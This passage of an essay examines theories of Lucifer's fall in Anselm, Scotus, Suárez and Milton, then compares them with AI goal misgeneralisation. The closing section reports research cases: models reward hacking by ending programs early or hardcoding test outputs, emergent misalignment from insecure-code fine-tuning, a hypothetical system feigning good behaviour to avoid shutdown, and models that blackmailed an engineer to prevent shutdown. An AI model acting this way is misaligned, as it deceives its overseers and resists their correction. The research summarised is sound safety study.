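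Timpe's reply seems a little too quick, because we do learn something when we learn that an event was likely. If a man who has not eaten for two days steals a loaf, his hunger helps explain the theft, even though he could have held back. But a passion would have to come from somewhere, and if God gave the same one to every angel, it would not explain why only some fell. Seeman's proposal has the same limit. An angel's direct awareness of his own goodness may make that goodness more vivid to him than God's, but this is true of all angels.

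Timpe is right that neither theory can explain why this angel fell and another did not. But one may still do better on Wood's harder problem, of how the sin could seem reasonable to the angel. If the angel overlooked a reason, he could have acted sensibly on the reasons he had in mind, whereas Rogers has to say that the angel saw both options and simply preferred the worse one.

### Milton's Satan

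In *Why philosophers should read Paradise Lost*, Mulgan (2026) develops an account of the fall from John Milton's 1667 poem, without insisting that it is what Milton meant. In the poem, God presents his Son to the angels and orders them to acknowledge the Son's authority. Satan takes this as a demotion and rebels.

Mulgan reasons that no perfect, rational creature would disobey a command he believed legitimate, so Satan must first have doubted God's right to give it. All the angels agree that they should obey this being if he really is God, the source of all value and of every angel's authority. But no finite mind can fully grasp what such a being is, so even in heaven the evidence does not settle whether he is God.

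Mulgan then uses an argument from the American philosopher William James. James thought that we may believe something beyond our evidence when we face a live, momentous choice that we can't avoid and can't decide on intellectual grounds. God's command puts the angels in this position. The loyal ones trust that God is who he says he is, and Satan refuses to.

This makes the rebellion easier to understand than Wood's cake does, since someone who doubts a ruler's authority has an obvious reason not to obey him. But it also makes Satan's guilt less clear. Anselm's devil knew that he was doing wrong, while Mulgan's Satan gives the wrong answer to a question that the evidence left open. Mulgan holds that Satan is responsible for his doubt, and his account depends on that claim.

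Satan refused to trust God, while Raphael, one of the loyal angels, trusted him, although both had the same nature and the same evidence before the command. Mulgan thinks nothing explains this difference. The angels' freedom is modelled on God's, and Mulgan says that even God does not know why he made one free decision rather than another, because there is nothing to know.

### Which explanations we can reasonably ask for

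If the angels were alike before they chose, like Augustine's two men, nothing about the devil beforehand can have guaranteed his sin, or the others would have sinned too. This is Barnwell's argument about the loyal angels, and it does not depend on economics. Anyone who disagrees has to say that the angels already differed, and then explain why God is not responsible for the difference.

It is therefore unreasonable to fault a libertarian who thinks the angels began as equals for being unable to explain why Lucifer fell and Raphael did not. The same thing happens in physics. Two uranium atoms can be exactly alike, yet one decays this afternoon and the other lasts a million years. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing explains why that particular atom decayed first, though physicists can still explain why uranium decays and how fast.

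We can reasonably ask what attracted the angels to sin and why the attraction was strong enough to tempt a sane mind. "Because he willed" answers neither question, so Wood was right to ask for more. Anselm supplies part of the explanation when he says that the forbidden good was a real good and that the angel was unsure of being punished. Wood adds that an angel could want perseverance more and still lose something by obeying. Neither explains why the loss should have mattered much to a creature who was already happy and knew how good God was.

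The comparison with atomic decay stops helping the libertarian when it comes to blame, however, because nobody blames an atom for decaying. Rogers can say that the devil, unlike the atom, acted for a reason and knew that he was doing wrong, which is enough to make the act his and make him guilty of it. It is much less clear that this justifies punishing him for ever and rewarding Raphael for ever, when nothing about either angel beforehand accounted for their different choices.

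## Scotus on the affection for justice as the will's freedom

If nothing about Lucifer beforehand accounted for his choice, a theory of the will still has to explain what sort of power could make it. Scotus addressed this question about two centuries after Anselm. He kept Anselm's two wills, one for happiness and one for justice, and called them affections. But he identified the affection for justice with the will's freedom, which the devil could not give up.

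Scotus lectured on the first two books of Lombard's *Sentences* at Oxford in 1298–99 and later lectured on the *Sentences* in Paris, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*. He seems to have kept revising the *Ordinatio*, the version he prepared for publication, until his death. He discusses the angel's sin in all three versions. The main text is *Ordinatio* II, distinction 6, question 2, which asks whether the angel's first sin was pride.

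### One will under two descriptions

Scotus says that every act of the will comes from one of two affections. The affection for advantage inclines the will towards whatever benefits the agent, above all happiness. The affection for justice inclines it to love a good for its own sake. Wanting one's own advantage is not a vice, since God gave every angel and human being this inclination.

*The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher 2024) quotes the passage in which Scotus says that the two affections are the same will, considered first as an intellectual appetite and then as free. An intellectual appetite is a desire for whatever the intellect presents as good. The two affections have separate names because they explain different things that one power does, just as we may call the same man a father and a judge to explain different things he does.

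Scotus explains the difference by comparing the will with sight. If sight had an appetite, it would pursue the most beautiful thing in view with full force. A will that was only an intellectual appetite would likewise pursue the best thing the intellect showed it. But because the will is also free, it "can hold itself back" from what it is naturally inclined to do. It can decline to act on the inclination, or act on it with less than full intensity.

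The affection for justice moderates the affection for advantage, which tends towards excess if nothing restrains it. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, adds that nobody can go on choosing for long without the affection for advantage, and therefore describes the moral life as keeping this affection in order rather than getting rid of it.

### The angel without an affection for justice

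To show what the affection for justice contributes, Scotus borrows Anselm's thought experiment of an angel created in stages and considers the angel at the stage when it wants only happiness. In Scotus's version, this angel has an intellect and an intellectual appetite but no freedom.

The angel knows by its intellect the greatest advantage within its reach, and it cannot want that advantage less than completely. It will seek its own good as far as it can, but it does not sin however much it takes, just as a dog does not sin by eating a roast left on the table.

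Scotus goes beyond Anselm when he concludes that the affection for justice, which the angel in the example lacks, is freedom itself. The example alone doesn't establish this. A car needs petrol to move, but petrol is not motion. Likewise, a will might need the affection for justice to be free without that affection being its freedom.

Scotus can reply that the angel he describes lacks only the power to hold back, and that this power is what he means by freedom. It then follows from his description that the affection for justice is the will's freedom. But it becomes less obvious why this power should be called justice, since someone can hold back for all sorts of reasons. Scotus calls it justice because it allows the will to want a good that does not serve the agent.

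Scotus's account of sin can look contradictory. He says that no sin comes from the affection for justice, so every sin must come from the affection for advantage. Yet an angel with only the affection for advantage cannot sin. The two claims are consistent if a sin requires both an inclination to one's own good and, in the same will, an unused power to moderate it. Similarly, a car rolls down a hill into a wall because of its weight, whether or not anyone is at the wheel, but we blame someone only if a driver could have braked.

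Scotus's angel is in this respect like Aquinas's carpenter, who goes wrong by cutting without his ruler. But the carpenter isn't thinking of the ruler, while right reason shows the angel the limits he ought to keep.

### The order of Lucifer's acts

Scotus tries to work out what the devil did first by asking which acts of will depend on others.

The will can want a thing or reject it, and it rejects one thing only because it already wants another. Anselm's miser, for example, gave up his coin because he wanted bread. So the first sin cannot have been a rejection, even of God.

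Being for something also takes two forms: a love of friendship, in which we want good for someone for that person's own sake, and a love of desire, in which we want a thing for someone. A mother who wants a warm coat for her son loves him with a love of friendship and the coat with a love of desire. She wants the coat only because she loves him, so the love of desire depends on the love of friendship. The first disordered act was therefore a love of friendship.

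Scotus then asks whom the angel loved in this way, and concludes that the angel began by loving himself immoderately. The angel did not sin by loving God, because God is so good that nobody can love him too much. He probably did not start with another creature either, since he had a stronger natural inclination towards himself. This agrees with the end of Book XIV of the *City of God*, where Augustine traces the earthly city to a love of self that went as far as contempt for God.

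Having loved himself too much, the angel wanted something for himself, and Scotus gives three reasons for thinking that this was happiness.

1. The desire was sinful, so it came from the affection for advantage. A will that ignores justice wants most whatever benefits it most, and nothing benefits a creature more than perfect happiness.
2. People want things because they are honourable, useful or pleasant. If the angel had wanted something as honourable, he would not have sinned. He cannot have started with something useful, because we want useful things for the sake of something else. So he wanted something pleasant.
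3. Each appetite most wants what best satisfies the power of knowing that goes with it, as the ear's appetite does with harmony. For a mind without a body, this is the happiness of the intellect.

His last step was to turn against God. The Ottawa thesis describes the same order in every case of moral disorder. We decide to love ourselves too much, then to love a particular good too much, and finally to hate God or our neighbor as a threat to what we unjustly want. For example, a man who steals from his firm may come to hate the auditor, whom he had no reason to dislike before.

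Scotus therefore doubts that pride, in the strict sense, is the right name for the desire that began the devil's ruin. A proud person wants to be superior, but this angel wanted a pleasure. Scotus thinks the nearest name is *luxuria*, the usual Latin word for lust, although an angel has no body and so cannot feel bodily lust. His answer is more informative than the traditional one because he says what the angel wanted and how the rest of its ruin followed from that desire.

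The beginning of the sequence is harder to explain. *The moderating will* concludes that the distinction between friendship and desire accounts for the angel's self-love better than the two affections do. The affection for justice inclines us to love things for their own sake, and the angel loved himself in this way. His self-love therefore seems to come from the affection for justice, which Scotus says never produces a sin.

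Scotus could reply that an angel's love for himself underlies everything he wants for his own advantage, and that only the amount of that love was wrong. This saves the claim, but Scotus still says much more about why excessive self-love, the first sin, would lead an angel to want too much happiness than about why the angel came to love himself too much.

### How anyone can want happiness too much

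Scotus considers an objection to his own view. According to this objection, all rational creatures want by nature to be happy. Since God made their nature, the desire is right, so nobody can sin by wanting happiness.

He answers by separating the will's natural inclination from its acts. Lex Christianorum's *Duns Scotus on Pursuit of Happiness* (2011), a blog commentary on a later part of the *Ordinatio*, explains that the natural will is always present and necessarily tends towards its own perfection but, like the heaviness of a stone, is an inclination and never produces an act. The inclination is always right, but the will can act on it wrongly. Scotus says that a free will does not have to want happiness as an appetite without freedom would, and has a duty to moderate its wanting.

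Scotus lists three ways in which someone can want happiness immoderately. A medical student, for example, does nothing wrong in wanting to be a surgeon. But she may want it so much that she cares more about being a surgeon than about the patients. She may want it too soon and operate before she has qualified. Or she may want to get the post by the wrong means, such as through her uncle on the hospital board.

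Scotus thinks the angel probably went wrong in one of three ways in wanting his final happiness, which consisted in God. The angel could have wanted it too intensely, caring more that God should be his own good than that God is good. He could have wanted it at once, although God had set a time for earning it. Or he could have wanted to have it by his natural powers, without grace or merit.

Two of these possibilities resemble earlier answers. Anselm's devil wanted a good that God did not mean him to have yet, and Aquinas's devil wanted to reach his happiness by his own power. Scotus can treat both as the same failure to moderate a desire that God gave the angel.

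The philosopher John Hare explains Lucifer's failure by distinguishing three ways of loving God that he finds in Scotus. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2* reports, we can love God without thinking of ourselves, love being united with him, or love the satisfaction that this union gives us. Lucifer started with the love of union, which is good even though it refers to himself, and came to love it inordinately as his own advantage. Similarly, a man who enjoys a witty friend's company may begin to care only about being amused, even though he still sees the friend every week and would say that nothing had changed.

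Scotus's account makes Wood's harder problem less severe. Wood compared the devil to a man who prefers a piece of cake to a fortune, but Scotus's devil wants the best thing there is, only too much or too soon. It is much easier to understand how a sane mind could want that than how it could prefer something trivial.

### Wanting what cannot be had

The devil had little to gain by wanting happiness on his own terms if he knew he could not get it that way. Aquinas thought the devil could not have wanted to be God's equal, because he knew this was impossible. Scotus disagrees in the first question of the same distinction, where he separates an effective choice, which leads someone to take steps towards a thing, from a simple wish. A man of eighty can wish he were twenty again without doing anything about it. The angel could likewise love himself so much that he wished for every good that God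 has, including a happiness as great as God's.

This helps Scotus defend God against the objection that he could have removed all temptation by giving Anselm's angels the forbidden good at the start. If Lucifer wished for a happiness equal to God's, no gift would have removed the temptation, because any happiness a creature can have falls short of God's.

But a wish for something impossible explains less of the devil's behavior than a desire for an attainable good would. People often wish for impossible things and rarely ruin themselves over them. For Scotus's account to work, the wish has to affect how the angel pursues the happiness he can have, for example by making him resent having to receive it from someone else.

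### Suárez on which happiness Lucifer loved

Medieval theologians distinguished natural happiness, which a creature can reach with its own powers, from the higher happiness of seeing God directly, which only grace can give. Scotus's word "happiness" could mean either. In his treatise on the angels, the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) asked whether Lucifer had sinned by loving his natural happiness too much.

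In Penner's translation, Suárez counts Scotus among those who thought so. Suárez reads them this way because the angel already had his natural happiness, so in loving himself he must have loved it too. He was attached to it as his greatest good, along with his own being and the perfection of his nature. Suárez notes that Scotus differed from the others only in classifying the sin as common or spiritual "luxury" rather than pride.

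Only one of Scotus's three kinds of excess, intensity, fits this reading. An angel can love too intensely the happiness he already has, but he cannot want to get it too soon or without merit, because God gave it to him along with his nature. Those two kinds of excess require a happiness he did not yet have. So if Scotus meant all three as real possibilities, he must have had the direct vision of God in mind for at least those two.

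As an explanation, natural happiness has the advantage that the angel actually had it. Seeman's point about Lucifer's vivid awareness of his own goodness would apply to it directly. But an angel who merely enjoys what he has seems to commit only a very small sin. Suárez himself preferred a grander one. He thought Lucifer wanted his own nature to have the union with God that Christians believe Christ's human nature received. This is pride in the ordinary sense, and it resembles Milton's story, in which the Son's honor provokes Satan to rebel.

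### Why the will can hold back

Aquinas and many others held that the will necessarily wants happiness and chooses particular things as means to it. Scotus's account depends on denying this, since a will that could not hold back from willing its own happiness would be like the angel without justice.

Scotus's denial rests on a division between two kinds of power. Fire burns dry wood whenever the two are close enough and nothing interferes. Likewise, the intellect cannot disbelieve clear evidence. He calls such powers natures. Only the will can act or not act when everything it needs to act is in place.

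To show that the will has this power even over its final end, Duns Scotus asks in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4* whether the will must enjoy that end once the intellect has grasped it. He first gives an argument that it must, based on the Persian philosopher Avicenna's saying that delight is the joining of one fitting thing to another. The final end fits the will, so joining the two must produce delight.

Scotus replies that a power that necessarily acts on an object keeps acting on it for as long as it can. The will controls what we think about. So if it necessarily enjoyed its final end, it would have to keep the intellect fixed on that end. But we often turn our minds to other things.

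The argument works well against the claim that the will is always bound to its end. It is weaker against someone who says that the will must want the end for as long as we are thinking of it, and looks away only when something else seems more pressing. The argument also helps Scotus by giving the will control over attention. MacDonald needed the angel to be responsible for not attending to what he knew, and that control could make him so. But if the angel used it to look away from God, the sin had already begun in his will.

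In Book IV, Scotus applies the same idea to happiness. A free will normally wants happiness when the intellect presents it, but it doesn't have to. It can hold back from wanting anything, even though it cannot reject happiness or want misery for its own sake. Suppose a woman sees that one of two job offers would make her happier. She can accept it, but she can also leave both unanswered. A loyal angel could therefore stay within his limits without turning against his own happiness. Anselm also thought it impossible to turn against one's own happiness.

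Scotus also changed the usual account of when the will has alternatives by arguing that it keeps its capacity for the opposite at the very instant it acts. We ordinarily think that someone about to sit down can sit or stand, and that he loses the alternative once he sits. Scotus imagines a will that exists for only one instant and wills something. If that act is free, its freedom cannot depend on any earlier moment, since there was none. The will must therefore be able to will otherwise at that instant, though this does not mean that it could will both things together.

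The idea suits angels, who had no long past in which to form a character or consider their options. Marenbon's *Robert Grosseteste, Peter John Olivi and John Duns Scotus on Freedom* reports that historians have treated it as a turning point in thinking about possibility and necessity, and have since found earlier versions in Grosseteste and Olivi. Marenbon thinks the three developed a new view of what freedom of the will requires, not a new theory of possibility. In Hoffmann's history, Scotus combines Olivi's version with a reworked form of Anselm's two wills.

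### Why it chose as it did

For Scotus, the will can moderate its desire for happiness or not, at the moment it chooses and with all the facts in view. If we ask why Lucifer's will did not moderate that desire, he answers that there is no cause except that the will is the will, and he compares the question to asking why heat heats. In his view, explanation eventually reaches a power that simply does what it does, and only someone who does not understand explanation would insist on going further.

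Scotus is right that explanations end somewhere. But heat always heats, so its nature explains why it heats and doesn't cool, while the nature of the will explains equally well why Lucifer fell and why Raphael did not. "The will is the will" therefore explains how either choice was possible, but not why each angel chose as he did. Scotus's answer is close to Anselm's, that the devil willed because he willed, but Scotus supports his with a general theory of the will.

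In his questions on Book IX of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, Scotus also argues that the will is open to alternatives because it can settle between them itself, not because it lacks something. A block of wood could become a table or a chair, but it lacks what it would need to become either by itself. A carpenter could make either and can decide which, and Scotus thinks the will is like the carpenter. This partly answers the objection that the devil was unlucky, since a carpenter who decides to make a table does not make it by luck. It does not explain why two equally able carpenters, with the same wood and the same wishes, would make different things.

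Some interpreters worry that this makes the will sound blind. Leal Ortiz (2016) starts from the same questions on the *Metaphysics* and stresses that Scotus's will determines itself but always acts for some reason, which the two affections supply. *Duns Escoto y la voluntad* argues against calling Scotus a voluntarist because the word is too ambiguous, and recommends distinguishing more carefully between the will's natural side and its free side.

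These authors are right that Scotus's devil had a reason to act, because he wanted to be happy. But he had no reason that settled his choice, and Rogers says the same of Anselm's devil. Anyone who thinks her defence succeeds can also use it for Scotus.

### Does the affection for justice have an aim of its own?

The passages on the angel mostly describe the affection for justice as a restraint. But the loyal angels also held to God out of love, and a restraint doesn't explain what they loved.

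On the usual reading, the affection for justice also inclines the will to love each thing according to its worth, and God above everything else because he is worth the most. A good angel is therefore one who ranks things correctly and does not put his own happiness above things that are worth more.

Thomas Williams argued against this reading in *How Scotus Separates Morality from Happiness* (1995). He thinks it conflicts with what Scotus explicitly says and hides how much Scotus's moral theory differed from other medieval ones, most of which based morality on human flourishing. On Williams's interpretation, the affection for justice matters because it makes the will free, and so able to follow requirements that have nothing to do with the agent's happiness. Those requirements depend largely on what God freely wills.

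*Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* (2010), which criticizes Williams, attributes to him the claims that Scotus's emphasis on the will was not moderate, that Scotus held a libertarian view of freedom for both God and human beings, and that, because of both, natural reason cannot know moral truths without some kind of revelation. The last claim is the most controversial, because it would mean that an angel could not have worked out his duty just by thinking about what God and angels are.

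The account of Lucifer supports each side on a different point. Scotus says God is so good that nobody can love him too much. This love is right without any command, as we would expect on the usual reading. But no angel could have discovered from the nature of happiness how long he had to wait for it, or that he had to earn it. God decided those things, and an angel who ignored them went against God's will, which Hare also takes to be the rule. Williams's interpretation fits the fall well if Lucifer's excess was haste, but the usual reading fits better if he loved himself more than he loved God, and Scotus puts immoderate self-love first.

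### How much Scotus owes to Anselm

Scotus names Anselm as his source, and most scholars have accepted this. Peter King disagrees, arguing that Scotus kept some of Anselm's vocabulary but changed his theory so much that he in effect rejected it. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, likewise says that Scotus kept Anselm's terms for the two affections but changed the account behind them.

Scotus's most important change to Anselm's account is that an angel cannot lose the affection for justice while it still has a free will. Anselm's devil lost this affection permanently when he deserted justice, but Scotus holds that it belongs to the will as such. Scotus also recognizes a justice that God gives as a gift and that a creature can lose, but he does not identify it with the freedom that makes sin possible.

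This also explains why Scotus borrows only one of Anselm's half-made angels. Anselm imagined another that had only the will for justice and willed rightly by necessity. Scotus could not use this angel because he identified the affection for justice with the will's freedom, which could not compel the angel to do right.

Scotus's change removes Gibson's main objection to Anselm, that on Anselm's account God alone makes an angel just, by giving him the will for justice. For Scotus, God gives every angel the power to be just, and each angel becomes just or unjust by how he uses it.

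Schumacher goes further than King and traces the theory to the Franciscans who taught in Paris two generations before Scotus. Around 1236, John of La Rochelle distinguished a natural will, which has a fixed tendency towards certain goods, from a rational will, which has a fixed tendency only towards God and can choose freely among other things. The same idea went into the *Summa Halensis*, a theological work named after his colleague Alexander of Hales, who held that a free will can choose between good and evil.

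John of La Rochelle thought the distinction came from John of Damascus rather than Anselm. John of Damascus, an eighth-century Greek theologian, used the words *thelesis* and *boulesis*, but Schumacher argues that John of La Rochelle misread him. For John of Damascus, *thelesis* is the rational will itself, which wants everything that belongs to human nature, and *boulesis* is a wish for some definite end, whether or not anyone can achieve it. On her view, the Franciscans had their own theory and wrongly attributed it to two earlier thinkers, and Scotus originated only the attribution to Anselm.

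Scotus's view does resemble John of La Rochelle's, but John's natural will includes an innate appetite for God as the highest good. In Scotus, the natural inclination is towards the agent's own perfection, and the will needs its freedom to love God for God's sake. This contrast between one's own good and the good in itself is closer to Anselm, as is the angel without justice, on whom Scotus's argument depends. Scotus seems to have used a Franciscan idea of freedom to rebuild an argument of Anselm's.

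How sharp the break was also depends on how we read Anselm. On Schumacher's reading, Anselm thinks justice is the key to happiness, and people who pursue happiness without it become slaves to their desires. If that is right, Scotus's idea of a will in which justice limits the pursuit of happiness is quite new. But if Brower is right that Anselm had already separated morality from happiness, Scotus was continuing what Anselm had begun, and his main innovation was to make the affection for justice permanent.

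Scotus cannot use Anselm's explanation of why the devil never repents, because Scotus's devil permanently keeps the affection for justice and, with it, the power to restrain himself. Scotus instead says the fall is final because God no longer gives the fallen angels the grace they would need to return. Barnwell asked why a good God would allow the devil only one chance. The question is harder for Scotus, whose devil has kept the power that the loyal angels used to stay loyal.

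## How a correctly specified AI system can learn the wrong goal

Scotus's devil kept the power to do right but did wrong. AI researchers have found a somewhat similar failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. The designers reward exactly the behavior they want, and the trained system is competent, but it pursues a goal they never asked for.

### How training selects a system

Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as the next word. Engineers usually start with random parameters, run the network on many examples and score its outputs. An algorithm then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the score.

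The scoring rule is the specification, the engineers' statement of what they want. Several of the experiments below use reinforcement learning, in which the network controls an agent, such as a character in a video game. The specification is then a reward that adds points for some things and subtracts them for others.

The specification affects the network's parameters only through the scores on the training examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the parameters can both score well on those examples yet give different outputs on others. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a given kind of network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others.

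Suppose a landlady corrects her new lodger whenever he takes a wrong turn on the way to the station, until he makes no more mistakes. He may have learned where the station is, or only to follow the tram tracks that lead there. She can't tell which, because he would take the same turns either way. She will find out when the city reroutes the tracks away from the station, because he will go the wrong way if he has only learned to follow them.

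Shah and colleagues say that a system has a goal in some setting if an observer can view its behavior there as carrying out a task well. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally, let alone desire it. It may therefore have several goals at once during training, just as the lodger's walks fit both "go to the station" and "follow the tracks".

The idea of a learned objective is older than these experiments. Shah and colleagues trace one version of it to Evan Hubinger and others. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) described a trained network that searches for the best way to reach an objective. This inner objective may differ from the outer one the designers specified. Goal misgeneralisation is broader, since a network can pursue the wrong goal without any such search.

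### Three senses of "no defect"

When someone says that nothing was wrong with an AI system before it misbehaved, they may mean any of three things.

1. The specification was correct: the scoring rule rewarded what the designers wanted.
2. The training was clean: no example or score taught the wrong thing.
3. The abilities were sound: the finished system can perceive, plan and act as its designers intended.

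*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) deliberately created an incorrect specification by altering the tests that check answers to 103 programming problems, so that the tests were wrong. A language model, a network that produces text, can still pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Training on these problems rewards cheating, and engineers call the result reward hacking or specification gaming.

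*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to tell a faulty specification from a wrongly learned goal. A system with a faulty specification scores highly while doing something nobody wanted, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal from a correct specification scores badly in new situations, by the same rule its designers trained it with. One system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

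### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

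In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

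"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with an end wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time. Their system had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The same correct reward had produced two different wrong goals in one system, since the actor ran to the right while the critic valued reaching the wall.

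The researchers expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation without relying on an observer's impression of what the agent is pursuing. For a path τ that the agent takes, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if something were pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if a mechanism were following some fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

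They tested this on a small grid. One agent walked reliably to where its target had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a series of moves and behaved randomly when it started from a different square, and the probability for it was 0.0674. The method is hard to use on anything much larger because it requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

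In CoinRun, the specification was correct, since the agent got its reward if and only if it collected the coin, and the agent's abilities were sound. Whether the training was flawed is debatable, because every reward was correct but the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably.

If the fixed coin counts as a defect in the training data because it fails to rule out a wrong goal, then all real training data are defective. Shah and colleagues point out that some features of the world, such as the absence of a major war, stay fixed throughout training, and that designers would have to guess in advance which of them matter.

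### An agent that followed the wrong guide

The researchers designed the CoinRun levels to make the failure appear. Shah and colleagues report another case, in a system built for a different purpose. Its agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape without knowing the correct order at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

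When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalty after penalty. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though the penalties were among its inputs and gave it the information it needed to change course. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of ability lowered its score only a little. The agent did worse with the bad guide because its abilities were intact.

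A system can also leave its training conditions by running for longer. In one game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples for reward, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent in rounds of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In rounds of 200 steps, it usually destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. An agent trained in rounds of 100 steps didn't do this.

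The agent had eaten some apples in training and gained reward for them, and it had never gained any for a shield, so the data in this game contained the information needed to tell the two apart. But an agent that went mainly for shields scored well enough in a short round that training did not correct the habit. This counts against attributing every case to missing examples.

The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a person asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks what each letter stands for before answering. Every example had two unknown letters. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known.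 It had learned to ask at least one question.

These cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but give little evidence of how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it.

### Was the specification correct?

In a game, the designers can see that the specification is correct because they have defined what winning is, but outside games they often can't. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues thought at first that the model might have learned to give informative answers to any question because most of its training questions were innocent.

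But the people who rated InstructGPT's answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. They may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned what they had rewarded. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues did not decide whether the model had learned the wrong goal.

Even in a game, a specification may leave open a question that nobody considered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designers wanted it to find lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but a reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't settle whether the goal was to find lines or yellow things.

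*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more troubling version of the problem. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The system may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineers would say about it. Both policies are optimal on the training examples, because the engineers made no mistakes there. The two differ only on code that would fool the engineers, which is where a reliable judge would be most useful. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment that fits more than one goal can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

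Shah and colleagues imagine an extreme case with two very capable systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but it behaves well because its model of the world predicts that the designers will shut it down if it doesn't. The two act identically during training, so no scoring rule based only on their outputs can distinguish them. This thought experiment doesn't show that training is likely to produce the deceptive system.

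### Faulty data with wide effects

Other research starts with training data that teach something bad. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a narrow set of examples of code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

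Other researchers have reproduced the result. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained four families of models on the insecure code and, for comparison, trained matching copies on secure code in the same way. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment. Scores fell after training on the insecure code in all four families. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions with bad medical advice and with reward hacking.

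The resulting misalignment is uneven, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Part of the misalignment apparently comes from what was already in the model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for a network than a change confined to the subject of the training. If so, the mechanism resembles the one in CoinRun, where running right was easier to learn than looking for the coin.

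Emergent misalignment still comes from faulty data. The specification rewarded code that nobody would want from a public assistant, so these models weren't correctly specified either. The experiments show how far a small fault can spread, but they can't settle whether a system with no fault in its training would go wrong.

It can be hard to tell whether training data are clean. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a misaligned model by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though the numbers would have looked harmless to anyone who inspected them one by one.

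*Shallow Beliefs* first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being well aligned. This did not prevent broader misalignment when the model then learned to cheat on the faulty tests.

### Right answers with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the recent work that bears most directly on correct specification. In 2025 Anthropic had published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown.

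Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, the conduct might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns from the text on which it first trained. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversation, whereas in the tests the model used tools such as email. The model also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

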